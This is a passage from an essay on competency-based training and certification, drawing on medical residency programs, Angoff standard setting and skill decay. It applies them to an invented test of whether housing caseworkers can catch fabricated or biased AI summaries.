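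Many of these programs rely on entrustment decisions, in which supervisors decide how much they can trust a resident to do alone. The programs break the job into entrustable professional activities, which are specific tasks that a supervisor can hand over once the resident is competent. Ten Cate and Scheele introduced the concept in 2007, according to *Obstetrics and Gynecology Modified Delphi Survey for Entrustable Professional Activities*. In Canadian anesthesiology, supervisors rate residents on a five-point scale, and the goal is for the resident to do the task with little or no supervision (*First steps towards international competency goals for residency training*). A law firm could similarly decide when a junior lawyer may file AI-assisted briefs without a second person checking them.

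Canada has tried this nationally through Competence by Design, a program covering 67 medical specialties, which had about 13,000 trainees when it began in 2017. The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada's *What is Competence by Design?* promises clearer expectations, more feedback and coaching, and fewer gaps in knowledge. The program still uses time as well as outcomes. By July 2024, 88% of the specialties had adopted it, and the college expected the rest to follow by 2026.

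#### What the evaluations found

*Evaluating Competence by Design as a Large System Change Initiative* (Hall, Oswald and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of the training program directors who answered a 2022 survey thought the change was going well. Directors described more coaching and better-informed decisions about who should advance. But they were judging a system they were responsible for introducing, and the evaluation team included Royal College staff. Hall and colleagues also found that some programs had reluctantly added the new requirements to their old training.

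Residents were less happy. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 report from Quebec's residents' federation in which 67% felt frustrated by the paperwork at least weekly. The number of assessments also varied widely. *Evaluation of a National Competency-Based Assessment System in Emergency Medicine* found that the average number of observations per resident ranged from 93 in one program to 230 in another. A third of the residents moved from the first stage to the second two months late.

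Filling in the forms is probably the smaller part of the burden. Zhou and colleagues cite a radiology study in which each form took about three minutes, so even 230 would take less than 12 hours. But residents at Dalhousie University reported spending about two hours a week tracking their assessments, and some worried that repeatedly asking supervisors for ratings was damaging their working relationships.

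The number of completed forms had become a new input measure. In *Motivations for Entrustable Professional Activity Assessment*, residents mostly sought assessments because their programs required them, and critics described residents gaming the system to get higher scores. The Royal College responded in 2024 with its *CBD Adaptations Plan*, which aims to reduce the number of observations and make more use of written feedback. The College also tells programs that the recommended numbers are guidelines and that it does not audit them. In *A Nation Engaged in CBME Program Evaluation*, Hall (2025) reports that speakers at a national meeting still described tension between measurement and learning, and harm to residents' wellbeing.

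No one yet knows whether the program produces better doctors. Its evaluators had not completed any studies of outcomes by early 2023. The Medical Council of Canada's *Linking Postgraduate Clinical Assessment to Patient Outcomes*, a project funded for 2026–27, describes the program's ability to predict performance after graduation as "largely unexamined." The project will compare outcomes, including deaths within 30 days of surgery, between patients of Ontario surgeons who trained before the change and patients of those who trained after it.

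Central line training covers one procedure, takes a few hours and follows a short list of steps, while Competence by Design is meant to cover everything a specialist does. Checking AI summaries against their sources is more like central line training, so mastery learning may suit it well. Requiring people to prove general competence with AI could easily create the kind of paperwork that Canadian residents complain about.

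### How a panel sets the pass mark

Many panels use the Angoff method. Judges imagine a person who is only just competent and estimate the chance that this person would get each item right.

Suppose a state agency's caseworkers use an AI system to summarize applications for housing aid. Three experienced caseworkers judge six sample summaries, four of which are faulty.

| Summary | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
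|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a landlord's letter that is not in the file | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Gives an income that differs from the pay slip | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Cites a real rule for something it does not state | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Invents a quotation from the applicant | 70% | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| Sound, routine application | 95% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Sound, with an unusual but correct figure | 70% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

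The averages for the faulty summaries add up to 2.8, so the judges expect a just-competent caseworker to catch 2.8 of the 4, or 70%. For the sound summaries, they expect her to accept 1.6 of the 2, or 80%. In a test with 40 faulty and 40 sound summaries of similar difficulty, the pass marks would be 28 faults caught and 32 sound summaries accepted. Requiring both marks prevents anyone from passing by flagging everything.

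The result looks more exact than it is. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible to estimate how a minimally acceptable person would do on each item, and treats setting a pass mark as a policy decision. According to *Insights into the Angoff method*, judges who discussed their estimates agreed more with each other but came no closer to examinees' actual results. The agency should therefore try the summaries on working caseworkers and show the judges the results. The choice of method can also change who passes. *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* (Yim and Shin, 2020) reports pass marks of 74.4 and 76.8 for two mock nursing exams in Korea, well above the traditional 60%.

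#### The cost of each mistake

Any pass mark will fail some competent people and pass some who aren't ready. In the table below, competent caseworkers catch 80% of faults in the long run, and those who aren't ready catch 60%. The figures cover only the 40 faulty summaries.

| Faults a caseworker must catch | Competent caseworkers who fail | Unready caseworkers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 40 | 2% | 21% |
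| 28 of 40 (the judges' mark) | 4% | 13% |
| 29 of 40 | 9% | 7% |
| 31 of 40 | 27% | 2% |

If the two groups are the same size and the two mistakes are equally harmful, a pass mark of 29 does the least harm. The best mark rises to 31 if wrongly passing someone is nine times as harmful as wrongly failing someone, perhaps because families would lose their homes. It falls to 27 if wrongly failing someone is nine times as harmful, perhaps because she would lose her job.

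Under mastery learning, wrongly failing someone does much less harm, because the person practices more and tries again. At a mark of 31, about 27% of competent caseworkers would fail once, but only 7% would fail twice. Retakes also make a low mark riskier. An unready caseworker who learned nothing from the extra practice would have about a one-in-three chance of passing within three attempts at a mark of 28, but only a 5% chance at 31. An agency that allows retakes should therefore set a higher mark than one that allows a single attempt.

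### Objections to competency standards

#### Narrow checklists

A checklist can give trivial and vital steps the same weight. Barsuk and colleagues' list had one step for keeping hold of the guidewire, which can otherwise slip into the vein, and one for telling staff that the catheter was ready to use. A resident could miss five steps and still pass. *Preparing interns for clinical practice through an institution-wide simulation-based mastery learning program* (Yee, Holliday and colleagues, 2024) describes a different program in which every intern eventually passed, but 10.5% did something dangerous during the assessment, such as leaving a guidewire inside.

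Test designers can hold vital items to a higher standard. *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* describes a method that does this for steps essential to patient safety. In *Standard setting anchor statements*, Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021) go further and ask judges how important each item is instead of how difficult. For the caseworkers, an invented debt that would disqualify a family matters much more than a misspelled street name.

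Some training programs require a perfect score. In *Simulation based mastery learning improves the performance of donning and doffing*, medical students had to complete all 21 steps for putting on and removing protective equipment. Only two passed at first, but 151 of the other 153 passed after training. A perfect score suits a short, fixed routine but would be an unreasonable standard for detecting AI errors, since even excellent checkers miss some.

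#### Disagreement between raters

Ratings of people at work often depend heavily on who gives them. Zhou and colleagues describe a study in which 89% of 153 American anesthesiology programs had, at least once, given a resident the same rating on all 25 skills. Among 1,849 residents in another American study, final ratings accounted for less than 2% of the variation in board exam scores. That is a very weak link between two measures of readiness to practice, though exams and supervisors may reasonably measure different things.

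More observations make ratings more reliable. A Swiss analysis found that acceptable reliability required about 12 assessments, shared among four supervisors. Training the raters may not help. In a randomized trial with 52 supervisors, a course on applying the same standards did not improve agreement. A detection task largely avoids disagreement between raters, because the designer knows where the planted faults are and a computer can check whether the person marked them. Designers can still disagree about borderline items, such as an accurate but incomplete summary, and should remove those they can't settle.

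#### Unequal results

Subjective ratings can also disadvantage some groups. Zhou and colleagues review a study of 5,049 anesthesiology residents in which women received lower ratings on 7 of 25 skills, and the ratings of residents from underrepresented groups rose more slowly on all 25. A Toronto hospital that used a more structured form found no difference between men and women in over 14,000 assessments. The form may have helped, but the hospital may also differ in other ways.

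Computer scoring would remove a rater's prejudice, but the test could still be unfair. A caseworker who checks files accurately but reads slowly, because of dyslexia or working in a second language, could fail under a strict time limit. The agency should impose a time limit only if the job has one, and should compare pass rates between groups before attaching consequences to the test.

#### Cost and teaching to the test

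Mastery learning can require fairly few resources once the equipment exists. The central line course took four hours, and *Use of a national continuing medical education meeting to provide simulation-based training* shows that a version can fit into a conference. Participants took a baseline test on inserting dialysis catheters, attended a talk, practiced for two hours, and then had to pass a test the next day. Training employees to detect faulty AI outputs would mainly require their time and a steady supply of new examples.

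Teaching to the test is harmless if the test closely resembles the job. An instructor who drills caseworkers in comparing summaries with files is teaching what the agency wants them to do. It becomes a problem when people can score well by other means, such as memorizing leaked items or learning that half the summaries are always faulty. Using new items and varying the share of faulty summaries would make both harder.

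### How soon people need a retest

A pass shows what someone could do on the day of the test. Skills then fade at different rates, according to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*. Skill in managing emergency airways declines four to six months after training, skill in keyhole surgery after six to eight months, and skill in inserting dialysis catheters after a year.

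*Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* compared separate groups of emergency doctors at different times after a course on treating children. Performance was 15% lower after six months, then held steady for some time, but by four years it was no better than that of untrained doctors. Some of the gap may reflect who was in each group.

Practice slows the decline. In one experiment covered by *Surgery and technical skill decay*, 38 people with no surgical experience learned two tasks. Those who kept practicing retained their skill, while the others had lost some of it by three months and more by six. A caseworker who checks AI summaries every day gets regular practice, but she rarely finds out which errors she missed, and daily work without that feedback may reinforce bad habits.

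*Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* (Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that many were small and stopped after a few months. The studies cover physical procedures, so they can't establish how often to retest people on checking documents. A short retest at six months would be a sensible start, with later intervals depending on the results. The agency should also look at which errors people miss. On a later retention test, almost all the residents who had learned to open a blocked airway gathered the main equipment, but only 55% gathered the backup intubation supplies. A refresher could concentrate on steps like that instead of repeating the whole course.

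### An illustration: testing housing caseworkers

The following test is an invented example for the caseworkers described above. It measures whether they can catch fabricated and biased output.

For fabrication, each caseworker uses the application file and the agency's rules to judge 80 AI summaries, about half of which contain a fault. She does this in four one-hour sittings during her first two months, with about three minutes for each summary and extra time if she needs it. If she thinks a summary is faulty, she highlights the passage that is wrong, so she gets no credit for a lucky guess. To pass, she must catch at least 31 of every 40 faults and accept at least 32 of every 40 sound summaries. Ten of the faults would wrongly deny aid to a family, and she must catch at least nine of those.

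The bias exercise takes another hour and, like the test for recruiters described earlier, uses a batch of recommendations. The caseworker investigates the AI system's priority recommendations for 100 applicants from each of two groups, then decides whether to report the system. Some caseworkers receive a fair set. Two raters judge whether each caseworker made the right comparisons and drew a reasonable conclusion. One exercise isn't enough to certify that someone can detect bias, so the agency uses it for feedback and reports only the overall results.

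A caseworker who falls short on the summaries practices with new ones, sees what she missed, and takes a fresh test. Until she passes, a colleague reviews her AI-assisted decisions. This review requirement is an entrustment decision that protects applicants and lets her keep her job. After six months, everyone is tested once more. The agency also plants a few faults in ordinary work, with the safeguards described earlier.

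For 300 caseworkers, the first round would take 1,500 working hours, five times as many as a one-hour course. Retakes and writing the test would add to that. The extra time may be worthwhile for people who decide who gets housing, but it would be excessive for a clerk who uses a chatbot to tidy up meeting notes. Before relying on the pass mark, the agency should check that those who pass make fewer uncaught errors at work than those who fail.

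### AI certificates with a practical exam

At least one commercial AI certificate requires a practical task. *The first hands-on AI Developer Certification* (Garrett-Smith, 2026) announced a supervised exam for software developers, with preorders due to open on July 28, 2026. Candidates use AI tools throughout, and examiners grade how well they direct the tools. The company, Certificates.dev, lets candidates choose among fixed versions of leading models from different developers. It argues that a company selling a model can't credibly certify people's judgment of that model's output, which is a fair point, though it comes from a competitor. The syllabus covers why a model may not know about recent software and why the same prompt can produce different answers.

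The developers' exam is closer to real work than a business certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, introduced in September 2026. The AWS exam tests judgment through written scenarios, so it reaches "knows how" in Miller's terms, while the developers' exam can reach "shows how." But the developers' exam may not show whether someone who directs AI well can also catch its mistakes. If the model happens to write sound code during the exam, a candidate who checks nothing could still do well. The examiners could test checking directly by giving every candidate the same AI-written code, some of it sound and some with planted faults.
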